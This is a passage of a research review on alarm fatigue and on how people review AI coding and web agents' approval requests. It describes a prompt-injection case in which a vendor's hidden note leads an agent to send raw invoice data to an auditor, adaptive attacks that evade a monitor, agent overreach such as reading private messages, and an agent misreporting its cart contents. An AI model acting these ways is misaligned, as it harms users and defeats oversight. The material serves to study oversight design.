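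The recordings can't show which interpretation is right. A controller may say nothing because they looked at the alert and correctly judged that the aircraft would pass safely, or because they never noticed the alert and the aircraft happened to pass safely anyway. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that controllers may have missed some of the alerts, and suggest using eye trackers in simulations to find out what controllers look at before and after an alert.

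The measured response rate also depends on what counts as a response. Among the aircraft that got a response in the recordings, controllers told over 90% about the other traffic but gave only about a third an instruction that could change their path. A study that looks for path changes on radar, as Wickens and colleagues' did, could therefore count a controller who had warned both pilots as not responding.

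No operational errors followed the roughly 2,050 alerts in the wider sample. This is reassuring about ordinary alerts but is weak evidence about rare failures. By the usual statistical rule, it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 700 alerts. The facilities in the study recorded more than 48,000 alerts over periods of about a week, so a rate that high would mean about 70 errors.

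Serious failures had prompted the study. US accident investigators had examined 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 and concluded that in each one, controllers either didn't notice an alert or didn't respond properly. The cry-wolf effect is only one possible explanation. At least three of these accidents happened within a few minutes of one controller handing an aircraft over to another, when each might assume that the other was dealing with it. There is clearer evidence that alarms irritated people, because another accident investigation found that someone had muffled a low-altitude alarm's speaker with paper and masking tape.

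### When almost every alert is false

Controllers in West Africa had a much less reliable alert. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that only two were true, a PPV of about 0.6%, which is close to the figure for aircraft cargo smoke alarms.

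In 258 cases, the system failed to merge position reports from radar and from the aircraft's own broadcasts. It usually showed one aircraft as two, then warned that the two were about to collide. In an example from the paper, the display showed two labels for the same aircraft at the same position, so a controller could probably recognise the mistake quickly.

The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen (73%) said false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic situation. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

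By the break-even rule, checking an alert with this PPV is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as doing the check. This condition is easily met when a check takes a few seconds and a miss could mean a mid-air collision. The 19 controllers who said they analysed the alerts were therefore probably right to do so, even though they would almost never find a real conflict.

The seven who inhibited alerts look more like the cry-wolf effect, but the survey had no question about whether they looked at the aircraft first. Other alerts in the system also warned of conflicts earlier and more accurately, so ignoring the last one was less dangerous than it sounds. None of the 315 alerts led to an incident.

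Self-reports can be wrong in either direction. Controllers may be reluctant to admit that they dismiss a safety alert, so the true number could be higher than seven. But the system produced only about one of these alerts a day, which seems too few to add much work over a whole shift. The controllers may have been describing the interruption when an alert comes at a busy moment. False alerts do seem to bother most of them, but the survey can't show how much extra work the alerts cause or whether they make anyone slower to respond to a real conflict.

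### How railway operators use past experience

For *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) spent 18 hours observing operators in a London control room that manages the electricity supply to railway tracks. Six operators, half of the room's staff, handled 22 alarms during that time. The researchers filmed them, noted which information sources they used in each 15-second period, and asked them about each alarm afterwards.

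Operators expected half of the alarms because they knew that maintenance or testing would trigger them. Such an alarm may correctly signal a change in the power supply, but it doesn't indicate a new problem.

Operators first noticed an alarm, usually from a banner on the screen whose colour showed the type of fault. They then decided whether to accept it as genuine, looked for the cause, and planned what to do. They usually consulted other sources before accepting an unexpected alarm. One operator suspected that a reading had dropped below its threshold, so he opened the page for another location. The reading there was low too, which he took as confirmation.

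Operators usually skipped this step when they expected the alarm. One operator, who had set up a test himself, explained, "because I know what it is, I accept the alarm". On average, operators dealt with expected alarms in about 23 seconds and unexpected ones in about 78.

They also used different sources. The reported averages imply the following shares of 15-second periods:

| Source | Expected alarms | Unexpected alarms |
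| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | 59% | 13% |
| Main display area | 22% | 52% |

The telephone calls were probably often with maintenance teams, so some expected alarms did get a check, just not on the screen. (The researchers' statistical tests treat periods from the same alarm as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.)

Easy access to information didn't always make alarms quicker to handle. Operators said they had too much information for six of the unexpected alarms and too little for the other five. They looked at the main display more when they had too little, but took about twice as long to handle the alarm when they had too much. Sorting through duplicate information may have slowed them down, or the faults may have been more complicated.

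Past experience influenced each stage after an operator noticed an alarm. When the evidence closely matched an earlier case, operators assumed the cause was similar. When it matched only partly, they filled in the gaps from memory and sometimes tried solutions that had worked before. They picked these descriptions from a list of 12 strategies the researchers showed them, so the list may have shaped their answers. The list also included judging by how often something had happened in the past, which is closer to using the PPV, but Dadashi and colleagues did not include this among the strategies they identified.

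Remembering a similar case changes how likely an alarm seems to indicate a new fault, but it isn't a check, because it provides no new evidence about the current alarm. An operator who knows that engineers are working on a section of track has good reason to think that an alarm from it is harmless. In the two-stage account of checking, this knowledge affects the first decision, whether to check at all. The relevant probability is therefore the PPV of alarms from that section during that work, rather than the PPV of all the room's alarms.

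This shortcut fails when a real fault happens in the same place as planned work. Operators said they had sometimes blamed an unexpected alarm on the engineers, and could have caused major problems if they hadn't noticed their mistake quickly. They saw this as a particular risk on night shifts, when most alarms come from maintenance. A general lack of time is unlikely to explain the shortcut, since the room had only about one alarm every 50 minutes. But operators said that at busy times it was hard to concentrate on alarms alongside their other work, much as a third job reduced checking in the laboratory.

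Dadashi and colleagues suggest that the display should show similar past alarms in enough detail for operators to notice how the current one differs, but they did not test this. A list of harmless past cases could make operators more confident when they wrongly match the current alarm to one of them, so a direct link to the maintenance team's current activity might be a safer addition.

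## Experiments on what an approval request shows

An approval request from an AI agent corresponds to an alarm as follows:

| Alarm | Approval request |
| --- | --- |
| A true alarm | A request for an action the user wouldn't want if they understood it |
| A false alarm | A request for a harmless action |
| Ignoring the alarm | Approving without reading |
| Obeying the alarm | Refusing without reading |
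| Checking | Reading the action details before deciding |
| A miss | Allowing a bad action |

If action details work like the raw data behind an alarm, they should help people refuse more bad actions without refusing many more good ones.

### How approval requests differ from alarms

An alarm is at least some evidence of danger, whereas agents usually ask for approval because of the type of action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most of the 15 production systems it examined ask about single commands or single calls to outside services. An agent that asks before every command has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Its requests leave the odds of danger unchanged, so their PPV is the base rate of harmful commands. If one command in a thousand is harmful, 99.9% of requests are false alarms, more than the 99.5%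 for aircraft cargo smoke alarms.

Users can get a lot of these requests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The main alternative was to let a language model review the actions, which gave users little control and little insight into its decisions.

In the plant simulation, a faulty container passed if the participant didn't respond, but an agent stops and waits, so an unanswered request is safe but holds up the work. Approving is the fastest way to resume the work, while a refusal may only lead the agent to try another way to get the same result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.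 They also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

Many users approve some requests without reading them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This can be reasonable, because some types of action are nearly always harmless. But developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more problems and face more requests.

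Understanding the details of a request can also take expertise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and attributed 31 of them partly to uninformative approval prompts, which showed commands but not their effects on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script, so a user could read the request carefully and still learn almost nothing about whether it was safe.

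Sometimes the request doesn't contain the fact that should decide the user's answer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, distinguish local violations, which are visible in the proposed action (such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient), from cumulative violations, which users can see only by connecting the action to earlier steps.

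In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to save the full invoice data, row by row, in a file called report.csv. Its next request is for permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so even a user who reads every detail of the request has no reason to refuse it.

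### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested how much people gain from seeing more. Their 80 unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- A short description of the action.
- The description plus the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient.
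- The exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order.
- The same facts as the third screen, organised by consequence.

The consequence screen began with the user's restriction, word for word. It showed the file's history beside the pending action, with one sentence about their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, participants read there that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. They could open the steps that supported this sentence, but had to judge for themselves whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

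| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

(The d′ values are calculated from the pooled decisions, with the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm.)

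People who were shown more information refused more requests, both safe and unsafe, so some of the fall in unsafe approvals could come from greater caution. But their ability to tell safe from unsafe requests (d′) also rose at every step. If people with the consequence screen had approved the same share of safe requests as they did, but had been no better at telling safe from unsafe than people with the short description, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests instead of 24%. By this estimate, caution accounts for about 12 points of the 31-point fall, and better discrimination for the other 19.

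The estimate is rough because only 20 people used each screen. Even if all their decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ between the first and last screens would run from about 0 to 1.1. The decisions weren't independent, because each person made 12 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The evidence that organising facts by consequence helps is weaker still. The last two screens contained the same information, so comparing them tests the effect of organisation alone. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the consequence screen, and the interval just excluded zero.

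It is also hard to tell which facts helped most, because the third screen added the user's restriction and the agent's history together. Real users usually remember roughly what they told the agent, so seeing the restriction again might help them less than it helped volunteers reviewing somebody else's task.

Neither of the two fullest screens eliminated local violations:

| Type of unsafe request | Approved with the full log | Approved with the consequence screen |
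| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Depended on a chain of several steps (overlaps with the rows above) | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

For local violations, both screens showed the restriction and the forbidden detail, yet people approved about a fifth of these requests. For long chains, a single sentence may be too short to explain how the final file came from the forbidden one. The groups are too small to show whether organising the facts helps more with some violations than others.

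Details about an action help only if they match what the agent will do. The design therefore takes these details from a record of the agent's calls, rather than the agent's own account, and ties each approval to the exact arguments the user saw.

The study with volunteers also assumed that the sentence about consequences was always right. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitoring software behind the screen on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed seven and couldn't classify six. If people stopped 76% of the violations the software detected and none of the others, they would stop about 68% overall, almost exactly the share they stopped with the log. A slightly unreliable summary could therefore remove the summary's advantage over the log.

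### Reading when danger is rare

Half of the requests in the four-screen study were unsafe. Real users face a far smaller share of unsafe requests, so they have to read many more requests for each unsafe one they stop.

Compared with the short description, the consequence screen took 17 seconds longer and led people to refuse about 6 more safe requests in every 100. If people performed equally well whatever the base rate, each additional bad action they stopped would require the following:

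| Share of requests that are unsafe | Extra reading time | Extra safe requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 2 minutes | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 minutes | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 hours | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 hours | 189 |

The screen with exact arguments took less time but prevented fewer unsafe approvals. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would take about 17 hours of extra reading to prevent each unsafe approval, so the simpler screen is no more efficient.

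In the earlier example, one action in a thousand would destroy eight hours of work, so reading was worth up to 29 seconds per request if the user always recognised the bad action. Moving from the short description to the consequence screen helps with only 31% of bad actions, so it saves an average of about 9 seconds per request but takes an extra 17. The change would be worthwhile if the bad action did more than about 15 hours of damage, or 18 hours if each needless refusal also wasted a minute.

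These figures are probably optimistic. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main problem when violations are rare, because people who have approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading. They suggest that future experiments vary the share of unsafe requests.

A better option might be for the agent to ask less often. The monitoring software raised five false alerts on 120 safe actions. If one action in a thousand were bad and the agent asked only when the software raised an alert, a user would see about 43 requests per thousand actions instead of 1,000. Reading those 43 on the consequence screen would take about 24 minutes, compared with 4.5 hours for answering all 1,000 from short descriptions. If people performed as they did in the experiment, the user would also stop 68% of the bad actions instead of 45%.

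The PPV of those 43 requests would still be only about 2%, and users might grow tired of them too. The software was also tested only on scripted variations of 24 attacks, and it could observe everything the agent did. It detected 86% of cumulative violations under those conditions, but 64% when the researchers hid some of that information and 75% when they adapted the attacks to get past it.

### Comparing account numbers

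Some details take no expertise to read. Banks have long sent customers a text message with the amount and destination account of a transfer, plus a code to enter on the bank's website to confirm it. Malware on a customer's computer can change the destination without the change appearing on the screen. The text message, which arrives separately, shows the account that will receive the money.

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested whether authorization protects people. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, participants played customers of a simulated online bank and made several transfers. The researchers attacked some of the transfers by altering the account number. These attacks succeeded 21% of the time when at least five digits were different, and 61% of the time when only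 one was.

Participants had to look at the text message to get the code, so they could hardly approve a transfer without the account number in view. The wrong number was also a purely local violation, which people could detect just by comparing two numbers, but many either didn't try or didn't do it carefully. This supports the result for local violations in the four-screen study, where some people also approved actions despite having all the necessary facts on the screen.

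The experiment doesn't show how often real customers would be fooled. They would have their own money at stake, which might make them more careful, but they would also face attacks much less often. A customer who has confirmed a hundred correct transfers has little reason to expect the next number to be wrong.

Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) concluded in *Display Security for Online Transactions* that people can't reliably verify long strings of digits. They expected longer international account numbers to make the problem worse, and repeated checks to cause apathy. They proposed that the customer photograph the computer screen with a phone, which would then compare the account number in the photograph with the one in the text message. The phone converted the photograph into usable text in 49 of 60 trials. The other 11 would have needed another attempt.

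This suggests dividing the checks between the agent's software and the user. Software can compare a recipient with the user's instructions or contacts and flag an address that differs by one letter. It can't always determine whether the user would want to send the file at all, so the user needs to judge that. An approval request that leaves both checks to the user wastes their attention on comparing addresses, which people do badly.

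### Looking closely and still missing the error

People can also spend minutes examining an agent's work without finding what is wrong. Two studies from 2026 looked at finished work rather than requests for permission, but the problem is similar because the user has plenty of evidence and must decide whether to accept what the agent has done.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied tests but didn't meet all the requirements. The researchers had told the programmers that the tests covered only basic functionality.

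In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero.

Participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but fixed only 28 defects. The researchers traced where their efforts failed:

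| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two more defects in other ways.)

In the plant simulation, checking a container always gave students a clear and correct answer. Here, people checked about as often as the students did at most of the PPVs tested, but they recognised the defect only about half the time. Many of the failed checks were generic, such as asking the same agent whether its code was right.

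Checking also left people overconfident. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect. Time spent was a better sign of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so we can't conclude that looking longer would have helped in the other tasks.

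More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, as the comparison with alarms would suggest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but people plausibly need to understand code to judge it, even if they have used many agents.

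After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. In the next three tasks, participants did extra checks as often as before but fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They may have learned what to look for, either from the feedback or from practice. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

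*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent that searched the web and filled in forms. The agent kept a detailed record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant trusted the agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

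The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Any display that lists an agent's steps risks misleading people in this way, because each step can be sensible in outline while the agent misreads a page or searches in the wrong place.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. It also marked whether the agent had met each requirement. Accuracy was 77.1% with this display and 72.9% with the ordinary record. The reported averages imply that participants identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the difference came from two correct answers that they rejected when using the ordinary record.

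People who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary record. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but if they are real, the time saved would not justify greater confidence in equally frequent mistakes.

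The marks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. They were based on the agent's account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. The consequence screen in the four-screen study used an independent record and showed no verdict, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the log. The tasks were too different to compare the two designs fairly, but this is still a good reason not to put a tick beside something that nobody has verified.

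### Reading a request and approving it anyway

A person may also fully understand a request and still allow it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

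Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The study varied who made the decisions. One group decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including every action that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

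The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a request reached them:

| Overreach action | User decides on everything | Model decides some actions | User sets rules first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
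| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All requests for overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided on every action did distinguish overreach from necessary actions, refusing about 60% of the former but only 6% of the latter (a d′ of about 1.8). The result for the consequence screen was similar, although the tasks here were different and easier to understand.

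The group that set rules first blocked the least overreach. The agent carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. People approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under "allow" rules. After adjustment, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on everything (95% interval 8 to 32).

Selection could explain part of the group's high approval rate, but not all of it. People who chose "never" got no requests in that category, so the more permissive people remained. But even if every overreach action that a rule handled were counted as a refusal, the group would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% for those who decided on everything.

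Yan's study can't show why this happened. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt the system was already protecting them and gave the remaining requests less thought. Of the 35 people in this group, 19 joined after random assignment had ended, which could also have affected the result, but it was similar among the 16 who had been randomly assigned.

Overreach made up 39% of the requests when people decided on every action, and 70% when the model had removed eight harmless actions. In the alarm experiments, people responded more readily when a larger share of alarms was true. In this experiment, however, people refused overreach no more often when it made up a larger share of requests, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8 seconds. They may not have realised that the model had already filtered out many harmless actions, and ten requests gave them little chance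 to find out.

Not all of these approvals are mistakes. An action can go beyond the task and still be welcome, as most people seem to have felt about the call to the airport. Someone who reads that travel insurance will add $12 and decides to buy it has used the details as intended. The purchases were also simulated and used no real money.

Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted participants' own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, participants judged examples of what an agent might do. In the group that set rules, 56 requests for overreach matched an example to which the person had answered "never". People approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one.

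Participants usually left the decision until later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 23 of the 35 about private information. When the agent asked those 23 people for permission to read their bank transactions or private messages, they approved 32 of the 46 requests. None of the assigned tasks required the agent to read private information, so "never" would have stopped both attempts without blocking anything useful, although participants couldn't know that in advance.

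## Tests and usage records of coding-agent approvals

Coding agents usually show the exact command in an approval request, so records of their use show how people respond when the details are already on the screen. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

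### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the requests. If one command in a thousand is harmful, someone who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.9% of them. Claude Code users refuse about 30 in a thousand, presumably because many of those are harmless but unwanted, so at least some users must be looking at some requests.

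The figure also leaves out people who have set the agent to act without asking. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips prompts altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often, according to usage records that Wu and colleagues cite. Some of them may have stopped reading each request and instead watched the work as a whole.

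Plans and commands are hard to compare fairly because plans probably need changing much more often. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal the first two problems. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unwanted, people who read both with equal care would produce exactly Anthropic's figures. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for changes before the agent has done any work.

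Reviews of finished code are another case where people often withhold approval. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes that agents submitted to public projects in 2025. Approvals rose from 28% of the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42% of their latest, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Many of the reviews that weren't approvals were comments without a verdict.

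Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing trust alone. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they didn't measure code quality and the agents received updates during the period. Better code would get more approvals and need fewer comments even if reviewers read just as carefully. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall, but the agents' code may still have improved.

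### One dangerous command per session

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The model blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

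Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts, refusals could fall with the number of prompts even if nobody became less attentive. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about 83% of those who saw it early approved it.

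The two sets of decisions also show how much a person would add to the classifier:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the dangerous ones it missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if the classifier handled routine requests and left them only a few to review, but the test didn't examine this.

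Every tester saw the text of the command, so we can't tell from the study whether the text helped. They might have refused even fewer dangerous commands if the prompts had been vaguer. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command would not have destroyed anything of theirs. The harm from a miss (M in the break-even rule) was therefore close to zero for them, and approving quickly may have been a sensible way to finish the job. Developers have more reason to read requests that affect their own code, although they may also have seen thousands of harmless ones.

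Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that figure, nobody can calculate their d′, and a low refusal rate for dangerous commands could mean either that they couldn't recognise danger or that they approved almost everything.

Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions that agents had actually attempted in employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic described switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

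Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is closer to ordinary work than the tester study, but users chose their own mode. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if it were no safer.

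### How much rarity could explain

The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. In the four-screen study, volunteers approved half that share of unsafe requests when they saw the exact arguments. One difference between the two studies is how common the dangerous requests were.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* provides another comparison, from over 40,000 rounds of a browser game. Players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock, and about a third of the commands were threats.

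| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests approved | Safe requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact arguments | 50% | 43% | 10% |
| Yan, user decides on everything | 39% | 40% | 6% |
| scalex.dev, all threats | 34% | about 33% | 45% for one routine command |
| Anthropic's testers | one request per session | 86% | not reported |

Players approved only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They were looking for threats, which also led to false alarms. 45% of the time, they refused a routine command that clears out old build files. The testers' commands were also clearly dangerous, according to Anthropic. Many testers could therefore probably have recognised the danger if they had expected any.

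When danger is rare, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before refusing. If the testers could tell safe commands from dangerous ones as well as the volunteers who saw exact arguments (a d′ of 1.45), refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands would correspond to refusing about 0.5% of safe ones. That would require much stronger evidence for a refusal than the volunteers required, but it would not necessarily be a mistake. A person who weighed approving a dangerous command against refusing a safe one as the volunteers seem to have done should require evidence this strong once the share of dangerous requests falls from one in two to about one in seven.

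However, if the testers refused 3% of safe commands, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse, the same ability would have led them to catch about a third of the dangerous ones. Rarity would then explain about half of the gap. The testers would also have been worse at telling safe commands from dangerous ones, perhaps because many didn't read the commands.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from visual search experiments, in which people looked for targets in pictures, including medical images and simulated baggage scans. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present, but their average d′ didn't change significantly. Smaller studies found larger drops in willingness, so publication bias may exaggerate the average drop.

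The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Coding agents give users similar feedback, because an approved command usually runs and nothing bad happens.

Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%, a shift of about 0.8 to 1.0 in the bell-curve units used for d′. The gap between the volunteers who saw exact arguments and the testers is about 1.3, so rarity could plausibly explain much of it. The gap between the game's obviously destructive commands and the testers' commands is about 2.3, which is too large for rarity alone to explain if its effect here is similar. It probably also mattered that the testers had no warning and nothing to lose.

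Rarity may also stop people from looking at all. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A clearer warning would help people who read a command and let it pass, but people whose minds have wandered may not see the warning. Anthropic's test recorded only the final answers, so it can't show which misses came from inattention.

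### Why operators checked alarms that were usually false

A request that appears before every command is no evidence of danger, so it is more like the green light in the plant simulation than the red one. This may explain why the testers behaved differently from the students in that simulation, who checked nearly every alarm at a PPV of 0.1, probably more often than the points justified.

When 2% of green-lit containers were faulty (an NPV of 0.98), students checked almost none of them. A tester who saw one dangerous command among 50 prompts faced the same 2% chance. Under the plant's scoring, a check at those odds was worth only 0.08 points, far less than the points lost from other work. The two results are consistent, because people rarely check when danger is that unlikely and nothing draws their attention to it.

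The four-screen study is closer to an alarm with a PPV of 0.5. Its volunteers were also there specifically to review requests, while the testers had coding to do. In the plant, adding a third job made students ignore most alarms at a PPV of 0.1.

Other differences make the comparison rough. The students had practised with feedback, knew the exact odds and lost points for each miss. The researchers also counted a check whenever a student opened the image, but a tester who read the dangerous command and misunderstood it counted only as having approved it.

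### What practitioners say they inspect

Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Some look for a specific detail, with 32% checking which file the request names and 25% focusing on the command or title.

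Many said they adjust their effort to the risk. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This resembles the two-stage account of checking alarms. It is a sensible way to save time, but it depends on noticing the risky request at first glance. If the testers used this strategy, they usually missed the risky request at that stage.

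A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but then the requests all seemed similar and "I stopped caring". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster, and others cited deadlines as a reason.

Some users pay less attention to approval requests when the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do. The reason is the lower risk rather than fatigue. A mistaken approval does less harm there, so reading each request can be a waste of time.

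Of the 115 survey respondents, 74% said they also review the agent's changes by hand afterwards. A later review can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it can't take back a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger. It may not even reveal the leak, because the command that sent the password can leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit their agents' actions.

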